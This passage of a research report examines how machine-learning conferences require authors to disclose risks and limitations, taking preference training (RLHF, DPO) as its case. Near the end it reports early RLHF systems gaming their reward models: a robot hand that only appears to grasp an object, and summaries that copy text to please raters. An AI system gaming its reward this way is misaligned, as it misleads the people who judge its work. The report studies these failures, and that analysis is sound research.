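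Under the guidelines, a paper on foundational research, meaning work not tied to a particular application, needs to point out a negative application only if there is "a direct path" to it. The guidelines give the example of deepfakes. A paper that improves the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that the work could help people make deepfakes for disinformation. But a paper on a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster.

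Preference training fits both examples. Like the generic algorithm, DPO is general-purpose, since its loss works for any preferences. It also improves a generative model's output, as judged by users, and the InstructGPT results show how large that improvement can be. Authors can choose whichever comparison suits them, and comparing their method to the optimization algorithm requires less writing.

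Xu and colleagues answered "no" on broader impacts. They described their work as foundational and said it did not lead directly to particular harmful uses "beyond those inherent to LLM alignment generally". The answer complies with the guidelines because it includes a reason. They also conceded that alignment methods have negative applications, but did not name any. On limitations they answered "yes" and pointed to a section that covers limitations such as a simplifying approximation in their theory and modest gains over an existing method.

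The safeguards question covers the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Xu and colleagues answered "not applicable" because they released neither. This is the natural answer for a paper that publishes only a training method, but it leaves out misuse of the method itself. Someone could use the method to train an open model on harmful preferences with their own data.

The instructions to reviewers are stricter than the guidelines for authors. NeurIPS's 2026 handbook lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications as an example of a clear ethics concern. Reviewers should raise it with the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the paper, which may lead to revision or rejection. So one reviewer could follow the handbook and object to a missing discussion, while another, following the guidelines for authors, would accept the omission because the paper is foundational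 research.

The handbook also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm, and says that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. However, the scoring system may discourage openness, because the top scores are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". If authors describe a way to misuse their method but have no remedy, reviewers can mark it as unaddressed, whereas reviewers would have to think of the misuse themselves if the authors had left it out.

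### Other conferences

ICML still requires every paper to include an impact statement, in a separate section at the end that doesn't count toward the page limit. If the work has only the well-established consequences of advancing the field, authors may copy a ready-made text of two sentences. The first is "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." The second mentions many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

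ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to discuss, and warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper. Authors who expect a flag therefore have some reason to think before they copy the text. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but they are also exempt from fully addressing those that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways".

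Both provisions make sense for many papers. A researcher who proves how fast an algorithm converges has little to contribute on its social effects, and a compulsory page of guesswork would waste both the researcher's time and the reader's. The provisions fit preference training less well. Training a model on different preferences is an ordinary use of the method, so this sort of misuse is foreseeable and not especially speculative.

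The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) leaves more to authors' judgment. For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page if authors feel that their paper raises questions under its code of ethics, such as questions about potentially harmful methods or applications. Everyone who submits a paper must read the code and acknowledge it. ICLR also expects contributors to discuss wider impacts "whenever necessary", but the code doesn't define when that is.

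ICLR requires authors to disclose how they used AI in their work and supplies a sample disclosure in its paper template. Someone who submits a new preference training method must therefore report any use of a chatbot in the research, but does not have to mention what others could do with the method.

Conferences on language technology have instead made a limitations section compulsory. EMNLP, one of the largest, required a section titled "Limitations" in 2022 and announced that it would automatically reject papers without one. Papers that had already gone through ACL Rolling Review also needed the section before they could be submitted to EMNLP. ACL Rolling Review did not require the section until December 2023. It now desk rejects papers that lack the section and does not allow new methods or results in it.

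A separate ethics section remains optional there, but authors must complete a "responsible NLP" checklist covering data, experiments, computing resources and potential impacts. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. Since 2025, EMNLP has published the completed checklists of accepted papers as appendices, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This lets readers as well as reviewers compare the answers with the paper.

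### The least that authors could write

Suppose three researchers devise a variant of DPO that gives less weight to preference pairs whose labels look wrong. They train an open model with 8 billion parameters on public data, and people prefer its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. They publish the loss and the code but not the model. They haven't tested whether general ability also improved, or whether the variant would make it easier to train a model on propaganda.

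| Venue | The least the researchers could write about risks | If they leave it out | If a reviewer finds it inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist answers: "yes" on limitations with a pointer to a short passage, "no" on broader impacts with a sentence of explanation, "not applicable" on safeguards | Desk rejection if the whole checklist is missing | A lower score or an ethics flag |
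| ICML | The ready-made statement | Possible rejection without review for breaking submission policy | An ethics flag |
| ICLR | Nothing beyond acknowledging the code of ethics on submission | No penalty, since the ethics statement is optional | An ethics flag |
| ACL Rolling Review | A short limitations section and the answers on the checklist | Desk rejection if the limitations section is missing | A lower score or referral to an ethics committee |

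The limitations section could consist of two sentences, for example that the researchers tested one model size and used only English data. These would be true and useful to anyone building on the method, but they wouldn't address misuse or general capability.

None of these venues would require the researchers to measure a change in general ability. NeurIPS would at least make them give a reason for not discussing misuse, but they could cite its allowance for foundational research. At ICML they could justify using the ready-made statement by arguing that the consequences of better preference training are already well established, though that argument gets weaker the more the variant improves on earlier methods.

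Conference rules set a minimum. Researchers could write much more than that, and reviewers could demand it. A paper that meets the minimum can still fail if a reviewer objects and the area chair agrees, so the effect of the rules depends on how often reviewers and area chairs enforce more than the minimum.

### How often conferences intervene

Checking whether a section exists takes little judgment, and conferences do it on a large scale. In the first year of its limitations rule, EMNLP (2022) desk rejected 225 of its 4,190 full submissions, or about 5%. Some of these papers lacked a limitations section, and others broke different rules.

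At NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers or area chairs can flag a paper for an ethics review committee, which comments on it but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. ACL Rolling Review reserves the right to reject papers whose authors have "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns", which comes closer to penalizing poor self-assessment.

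Rejections on these grounds have been rare in the years with published figures. NeurIPS rejected four papers in 2020. In 2021 it rejected one and conditionally accepted several others (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026). The ICLR chairs screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

Organizers have occasionally tried a public warning instead. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a study of internet censorship that had collected data through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After a long debate, the program committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues took the case as a sign that such oversight works less well when a field has not agreed on its norms. Researchers working on preference training also have no settled norm for discussing dual use.

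### What authors do after an ethics flag

An ethics flag may affect later versions of a paper, which a count of rejections would miss. Nishi and colleagues studied this at ICLR, the only one of the three big machine learning conferences that makes all its submissions and reviews public. They examined whether authors whose flagged papers did not get into the conference still addressed the ethical concern when they published the work elsewhere.

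A dataset of 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 contains 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The data for 2021 contained no public flags. Submissions also grew quickly over this period, so the rise doesn't by itself show that reviewers became more concerned about ethics.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The researchers searched a publication database for later versions, using titles, authors' names and terms from the abstracts, because authors often change a title or add colleagues. From 6,618 candidates, they kept the 601 best matches, read each alongside the original submission, and confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project.

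For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical: limitations, discussion of harms, or claims | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
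| Primarily methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern. In the other 76, they had taken steps such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining approval from a review board, adding safety evaluations or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues concluded that flags seldom redirect research.

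For self-assessment, however, the 153 rhetorical changes matter as much as the 76. In these cases, authors rewrote their discussion of limitations or harms, or toned down their claims. If a reviewer flagged the hypothetical DPO variant for ignoring misuse, a good response might be to add an honest paragraph on misuse, since the researchers cannot make the loss reject bad preferences. The study would record that response as rhetorical. It does not break down the 446 cases by type of concern, so it is unclear how often a flag about misuse led to a better discussion of it.

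The comparison also can't show why authors made a change. They may have added a safety evaluation because of the flag, or they may have added one anyway. A useful baseline would be how often authors change their methods after purely technical criticism from a conference that rejected their paper. If that were also about one time in six, the problem would lie in peer review generally rather than in ethics review.

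The researchers point out that a team that abandoned its project because of a flag would leave no resubmission to find, so the study may underestimate the effect. They traced only 446 of the 1,857 papers, or 24%. The share of all teams that changed course would be 4% if none of the untraced teams did and 80% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the 17% applies only to resubmissions that the researchers found. They also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes before publication.

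### Why concessions disappear

To learn about motives, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases, chosen to cover different outcomes and types of concern. Authors often replied at length to the ethical criticism and made partial concessions that were missing from the later paper. The researchers attribute this to incentives. Reviewers can raise their scores during the discussion, but they have no influence over a paper once it is out, and the next conference's reviewers may never raise the issue.

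In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper 6, while the others, who had not mentioned ethics, gave it 4 or 5. An author with those reviews would naturally work on the technical objections first. Several authors treated the ethical criticism as a misunderstanding between disciplines rather than a reason to change the research.

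The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmitted paper as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and saw reviews mainly as a way "to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

The remaining author accepted several criticisms as fair but saw the central one as a matter of presentation. The team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The author described peer review as "an editorial process", although these revisions involved a good deal of new research. Three volunteers can illustrate how some authors think, but not how common their views are. People who feel that reviewers treated them unfairly may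 have been more willing to talk.

### Keeping a concern alive after rejection

Nishi and colleagues recommend above all that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without revealing the earlier reviews to the new panel. This would keep a doubtful flag from prejudicing the new reviewers, which is a danger because often only one reviewer raised the concern. The process would depend on authors being honest. Organizers could check a claim against ICLR's public records, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if their authors agree.

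They also propose requiring authors to make an early ethics submission before the full paper. Reviewers could then comment while the authors could still change the data collection or the experiments. For a preference training paper, reviewers could ask for a test of general capability before the team had spent its computing budget. This would add another round of reviewing at conferences that already struggle to manage one. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers because the growth in submissions has strained its review system.

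They also recommend matching ethics reviewers more closely to the subject of the paper, because authors tend to dismiss criticism from people they think have misunderstood the work.

ACL Rolling Review already requires authors who resubmit a paper to link to the earlier version and respond to every weakness that reviewers raised, either by describing a revision or by arguing against the point. Editors can desk reject resubmissions that ignore relevant feedback. New reviewers see the old reviews only after submitting their own, so they form an independent view first. The requirement covers only resubmissions to ACL Rolling Review, so the earlier reviews are not passed on when authors submit the paper to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR instead.

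## What researchers write when they are asked about consequences

When a conference requires authors to discuss the consequences or limits of their work, most write something, usually about a paragraph. They seldom report doing anything about the harms they name. Most of the evidence comes from four studies of machine learning and language technology papers. None of the studies covers preference training separately, but they show what authors typically disclose, which gives a baseline for judging papers on RLHF and later methods.

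### How much authors write

NeurIPS required a separate impact statement only in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, along with each paper's subject area and its authors' institutions. The median statement was 138 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

To count the authors who had opted out, the researchers read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and treated all longer ones as real attempts. They classified 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs. Another reader might have classified some differently, since 74 statements were ambiguous. Some authors, for example, implied that the question didn't apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications. Counting all or none of the ambiguous cases as opt-outs would give 11% or 7%. The 60-word cutoff matters more, because a statement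 that denied any consequences in 80 words was not counted as an opt-out.

Papers on theory (25%) and optimization (24%) opted out of discussing consequences most often, while papers on applications (2%) and the social aspects of machine learning (1%) rarely did. A high rate in theory was expected because NeurIPS had exempted very theoretical papers, though most theory papers still discussed consequences.

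Few authors spent long on their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one, which is not enough time to investigate how other people might use a method. Only 16% had asked anyone outside the team for help. Some supporters of the rule said the thinking was the most valuable part, but many respondents saw the statement as a burden. The survey was small and open to anyone online, so its respondents may not be typical.

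### What happens when the rule changes

In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required it. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found a discussion of impacts in 768 of them, or 32.9% (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022).

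To check whether the search had missed any, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of impacts. That sample is small. If a fifth of the remaining papers discussed impacts in terms the search didn't cover, a sample of 12 would still have about a 7% chance of including none of them. The true share of papers discussing impacts would then be 46%, which is still a steep drop from the year before.

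Page limits may also have contributed to the drop, along with the statement becoming optional. The statement didn't count toward the page limit in 2020 but did in 2021. NeurIPS allowed an extra page in 2021, but authors could use it for anything, and some may have wanted it for another experiment.

ISMIR 2024, a conference on music information retrieval, offers a useful comparison because it gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined the conference's 133 papers and found that only 37 (28%) used the page. Six of those reported only that an ethics board had approved the work, and two others also discussed no possible harm, which left 29 that did. Lack of space therefore can't fully explain why authors don't discuss harms, at least in that field.

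Researchers write limitations sections when conferences require them. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before it became compulsory. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the rule, and reached 100% at EMNLP 2025.

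| Papers | Rule | Share with the text | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory impact statement | 90%, leaving out opt-outs | 138 words |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional discussion of impacts | 32.9% | 113 words (main text only) |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page on ethics | 28% | 148 words |
| EMNLP 2021 | Optional limitations section | Under 10% | 151 words |
| EMNLP 2025 | Compulsory limitations section | 100% | 139 words |

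Authors tend to write between 110 and 150 words, whether the paragraph is voluntary or required and whether it covers harm to society or flaws in the experiments. The rules seem to affect how many authors write a paragraph much more than how long it is.

Authors can also comply without discussing consequences. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement, for which its guidelines cover funding, conflicts of interest and participants' consent. Barnett and colleagues found the statement in 49 of 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025. Many authors wrote a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went further. Some discussed ethics elsewhere in the paper, so the statements alone understate how much thought they gave it.

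The current NeurIPS checklist produces similar answers. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) marked the question on broader impacts "NA" on the grounds that its method was a foundational advance without a specific application. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) said its authors did not believe the work had direct societal impacts. It answered a separate question, on whether the research followed the code of ethics, with "Nothing was harmed in the process of writing this paper."

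*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered "yes" when asked whether it discusses its impacts, but its authors explained that they had no societal or ethical concerns because the work was mostly theoretical. These three papers are illustrations and not a sample, but the last one shows why counting "yes" answers would overstate how many authors discuss harm.

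### Familiar harms and technical merits

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) examined what the 2020 statements were about, using a random sample of 300. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes and revised the themes with the coauthors until further statements added little new.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
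|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Ability to generalize | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

These figures give passing mentions the same weight as careful analyses, and they include mentions of both benefits and harms. Some authors used "bias" to mean discrimination and others used it to mean statistical error, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not always tell which was meant.

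The most common theme, efficiency, is mainly a technical merit. Authors often presented efficiency, accuracy and wide applicability as good consequences without explaining what they would do for society. This matters for capabilities externalities because researchers readily wrote that their methods made systems more capable, but usually listed this as a benefit. A few also saw drawbacks, including one team that noted that a method that extended AI to more applications also raised serious privacy concerns.

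Other authors argued that their improvement was too small to matter. A team that reconstructed people's bodies in 3D from images wrote that its method improved existing capabilities without introducing a "radical new capability" and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. Each paper in a long series could make the same argument, even if together they made misuse much easier.

Another paper in the sample, on learning from human preferences, warned about technical failure rather than misuse. It said that a designer who chose an inappropriate target could cause "unexpected behavior in the real world".

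Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance between good and bad consequences across all 1,898 statements. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms of "positive" and "negative", then counted how often those words appeared. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" also outnumbered those of "limitation", by an average of 1.3 to 0.6.

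The researchers called this a crude proxy. An author can describe a benefit, such as a use in healthcare, without any synonym of "positive", or warn of deepfakes without any word from the negative list. The two lists may also differ in length or in how common their words are in ordinary English, so equal counts would not have shown equal attention.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found some impact statements that described only benefits, and others that mentioned a harm only briefly, at the end. One team listed the good uses of its reinforcement learning method, then added that any such method might have military uses and that "Our work is no exception." By 2021 NeurIPS was asking specifically about negative impacts, but Liu and colleagues found that 36% of the statements they read closely discussed positive impacts, though most of these statements discussed harms too.

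### More limitations in the same space

Limitations sections serve a different purpose and mostly describe weaknesses in the research. Thaeprasit and colleagues analyzed 16,067 of them by having a language model split each section into short passages and label them. The researchers revised the list of categories as new kinds of limitation appeared. On 150 sections that people had also labeled, the model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels. The human labelers agreed with each other only moderately, so some categories have unclear boundaries.

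The biggest change was in what the researchers call scope limitations, where authors name something their study left out, for example because they tested only English or only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The share of sections with such a limitation rose from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% in 2025. Over the same period, the average number of kinds of limitation in a section rose from under two to about three. Sections did not get longer, so authors now write less about each kind.

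Scope limitations help readers judge how far to trust a result. They are also easy to admit, since a reviewer can see which models and languages the experiments covered. An author concedes less by writing "we tested only small models" than by explaining why the method might fail on large ones.

Scope limitations became more common than methodological ones at almost exactly the time EMNLP introduced its mandate. Thaeprasit and colleagues say they can't show that the rule led authors to choose scope limitations as the easier admission. Large language models spread through the field at the same time, and many teams could not afford to test the biggest ones, so they would have had more scope limitations to report regardless of the rule.

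The mandate also changed who wrote limitations sections. The sample contains fewer than 100 of these sections for each of 2020 and 2021, all written voluntarily, and thousands a year from 2023 on. The averages could therefore have shifted even if no author had changed habits. Comparing the same authors before and after the mandate, or similar conferences with and without one, would better show whether it changed what authors write.

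Authors also have a modest tendency to follow a limitation with something more hopeful. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 40.2% of the passages that come right after a limitation, and are not limitations themselves, proposed future work. Much of this could happen by chance, because three-quarters of all sections mention future work somewhere. When the researchers shuffled the order of passages within each section, the figure was still 32.8%.

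The tendency to put good news before bad was stronger when authors admitted that their method performed worse than others. They had just reported a strong result in 23.3% of these cases, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled sections. None of this proves that they meant to soften the admission, because proposing a remedy or giving context is also a natural way to write.

In 90 papers from 2025, the limitations section stated no limitations. In some of these, the authors proposed extending the work to other cases in the future, and readers had to infer that the study had not covered those cases.

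Limitations sections rarely mention harm to society. Of the 16,067 sections, 246 (1.5%) mention potential for misuse, and 2.8% mention unfair treatment of particular groups. These figures may understate what authors disclose, because the study did not cover separate ethics sections, where authors may also discuss harm. None of the 40 categories of limitation covers gains in general capability. The language model could propose a new category when a passage did not fit the existing ones, so limitations sections probably mention such gains very rarely, if at all.

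### Naming a harm and leaving it to others

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 impact statements to see whom authors held responsible for preventing harm. In 14%, authors wrote about malicious users, often people who might make deepfakes or spy on others. In 18%, authors warned against using the method in the wrong setting. Liu and colleagues interpret both as signs that authors felt they had little control over the consequences.

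This interpretation is a little unfair to the authors. The NeurIPS guidelines told them to consider misuse, and anyone who publishes a general method loses control over it. For preference training, a warning that someone could train a model on harmful preferences would be a useful disclosure, not an evasion. The figures on mitigation are more informative. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 11% of the statements and carried one out in only 2.2%, or five papers.

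Some of the proposals were very broad. One team warned that its algorithm could help people identify minorities and discriminate against them. It wrote that no one should be able to use the algorithm for harmful purposes, but didn't explain how to prevent such use. Another team, concerned about the energy needed to train large models, was more concrete and supplied an algorithm that needed much less computation.

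Another team worried in its impact statement that AI agents might not share human values, and suggested fine-tuning them on human preference data before deployment. Researchers who work on preference training can't offer it as a remedy in the same way, because they also have to discuss its risks.

Authors also passed responsibility on. Some told practitioners to take care, with little guidance on how, and some left the problem to future work. Others argued that their paper shared the risks of its whole field and added none of its own. This argument appears in a 2021 paper on clustering and in Xu and colleagues' checklist answer. In the 2020 sample, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% of statements indicated who should act, and another 7.3% recommended action without naming anyone.

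The gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it also appears where the danger is obvious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined the treatment of ethics in 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for security testing. While 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse their system, only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access for security reasons or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers kept their own experiments from causing accidents.

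The size of the gap depends on what counts as a countermeasure. Including general security advice raises the 15% to 33%. The researchers also tried a very generous count, which treated any unreleased code as a precaution and any laboratory safeguard as a sign that the authors had recognized the risk. On that count, 96% recognized the risk and 70% acted on it. Among authors who acknowledged misuse, 52% offered general defensive advice or a concrete countermeasure, compared with 9% of those who did not. The audit covers only what authors reported, so some may have taken precautions they left out of the paper.

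Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better language models would make the same system more dangerous. Preference training raises a similar question, since other people can apply the methods to stronger models than the ones researchers tested.

Ethics reviewers also mostly ask for more discussion rather than action. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing some in 6%. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and 27% asked for steps to reduce harm. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to "fix" two ethical problems but should explain how these affected the value of their model.

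Some reviewers also accepted the argument that a risk belongs to a whole field. In 14 reviews, they described the issue as part of a larger one, and a few gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. Others instead asked the authors to discuss how the general problem applied to their own work.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions in every reply. These were promises made during review, so they don't show what the authors eventually changed. The NeurIPS sample also leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public, so it may omit the most serious cases and the least cooperative authors.

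### Why the statements are thin

Poor guidance explains part of the pattern in 2020. NeurIPS gave authors only a few sentences of official instructions, and Ashurst and colleagues found that they understood the task in very different ways. Some wrote only about benefits, perhaps because funding agencies use "broader impacts" in that sense. Others considered only effects on their own research field, or only harms that might occur within the next six months. Respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey were unsure how their statements would be assessed and wanted examples to follow.

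Better guidance changes what people write, as the NIME statements show, but authors may do only what it asks. In 2021 NeurIPS gave examples of harms and asked for ways to reduce them, but few authors who wrote a statement proposed any. So clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough unless authors have some reason to follow them.

Incentives explain more of the evidence. Conferences check that a paper has a section on consequences, and almost every author writes one. But conferences seldom penalize a weak section, and authors rarely spend more than two hours on it. Spending longer would take time from the experiments, which matter more to reviewers. Describing a serious harm also gives critics something to quote.

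The broad figures don't show that company researchers disclose less than others, although commercial interests might discourage disclosure. In 2020, all-industry teams opted out slightly less often than academics, at 7% against 11%, but the industry group was small. Limitations sections mentioned misuse about as often in papers written entirely at large companies as in papers with no large-company authors.

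Commercial interests may have more influence on which harms people name. Of the 29 ISMIR papers that discussed harms, 13 mentioned copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 had an ethics statement, and only two of those statements mentioned possible infringement. In six, the authors assured readers that they had obtained their data legally. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies are wary of admitting the risk. This is plausible, but they chose some of the 25 papers themselves, and with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

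The remaining explanation is that authors can't predict how people will use a general method. This fits the high rate of opting out in theory and optimization. Most researchers also have no training in forecasting social effects, and Prunkl and colleagues argue that specialists from other disciplines could help. But the difficulty of prediction doesn't explain the cyberattack papers, whose authors could hardly have missed the potential for harm, or why computer vision papers, which have well-known links to surveillance and deepfakes, had shorter statements in 2020 than language papers.

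Authors can say more about consequences if they put in more effort. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had the longest broader impact statement in 2020, at 4,337 words, about 31 times the median. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, even though GPT-3 was a general-purpose model whose uses were at least as hard to predict as those of most methods. The long discussion of harm did not prevent the paper from winning one of the conference's best paper awards.

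Few teams could copy this easily. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analyzing ethical effects, and a contributions section credited the people who studied threats and fairness. The team was also describing a model it had built and could examine. Researchers who publish only a training method have less to examine, because the effects depend on the model and data that others choose.

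A longer discussion of consequences is not necessarily better, and a preference training paper could cover the main risks briefly. Researchers can't predict every use of a new DPO variant, but training on harmful preferences is an obvious one, and they can measure a gain in general ability rather than predict it.

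## What the papers that established RLHF say about their risks

The researchers who established RLHF reported its technical failures from the start, often with measurements. They began to discuss misuse in 2020, the year NeurIPS first required papers to include a statement on consequences. They nearly always presented greater model capability as a benefit. Six papers from 2017 to 2022 show how they assessed their own work over time.

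### Six papers and six questions

A reader can ask six questions of each paper: whether it names a technical failure, a misuse, a gain in general capability, or a risk of false confidence, whether it offers evidence about the risks it names, and whether it explains what its authors did about them. A gain in capability counts only if the paper treats it as a possible harm, because nearly every paper on a new method reports better performance at something.

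NeurIPS had no rule on societal impact when Christiano and colleagues posted *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in June 2017, or when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in September 2019. Authors who didn't discuss misuse in those years were following their field's normal practice, so the omission is not a sign of evasion.

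*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, the only year the conference required an impact statement. InstructGPT appeared there in 2022, after the paper checklist had replaced the statement.

Anthropic posted the remaining two papers online without publishing them at a conference, so no conference rule applied to them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a chat assistant on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human judgments of harmlessness with those of an AI model that followed a short list of written principles.

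Conference papers have page limits, so authors may shorten a discussion of risks or move it to an appendix for publication. The quotations below come from the preprints, which have no such limits.

| Paper | Technical failure | Misuse | Capability gain as a harm | False confidence | Evidence | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017 | Yes, "bizarre behavior" | No | No | No | Experiments on the failure | Collected feedback throughout training |
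| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, raters rewarded copying | No | No | Yes, testing with the same raters is "perilous" | Rates of copying and accuracy | Published samples, planned better data collection |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, over-optimization | Yes, by "malicious actors" | Partly, as job losses | Partly, advised study of harms before release | On over-optimization only | For misuse, saw "few obvious solutions" |
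| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Yes, false and toxic answers | Yes, "easier to misuse" | Only through misuse | Yes, alignment is "not a panacea" | Toxicity tests | Compared ways to control access, left refusals to later work |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Yes, reward models fooled | Yes, "flip the sign" | No | Yes, perhaps aligned only "on the surface" | On failures and on helpful-only models | Trained for harmlessness as well |
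| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | Yes, preachy stock phrases | Yes, "pernicious systems" | Only through misuse | Yes, less human observation | On failures and on helpful-only models | Adjusted principles and labels, nothing on misuse of the method |

Christiano coauthored the first four of these papers, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, coauthored all except InstructGPT. The table therefore shows how one small group's disclosure habits changed, not what researchers in general disclose.

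### Failures the authors found themselves

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of the programs' behavior. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the start, the programs' behavior moved away from the clips that the reward model had learned from. In Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The team concluded that feedback must continue during training.

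*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports this as an experimental result, since its main text has no section on limitations. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gives another example. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected this.

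Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem with text. Raters preferred their model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but the model mostly copied. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. Raters liked the first three sentences of the text even better than the model's summaries.

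The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries themselves and found 29 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before this training. But they had wanted good summaries and had trained a model to satisfy hurried raters. They warned that testing a model with the same raters who trained it shows only that it has learned to please them. They clearly disclosed this risk of false confidence before any conference asked for such disclosures.

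A year after the team admitted this flaw in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same people, set out to fix it. They trained raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimization. They trained models with different KL penalties, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others, and asked people to rate their summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement while people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

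The paper reports this, its most important technical weakness, among the results. The paragraph labeled "Limitations" covers only time and cost, such as the 320 GPU-days needed to train the larger model. Someone who surveyed only limitations sections would learn that the method is expensive, but not that its reward model fails under heavy optimization.

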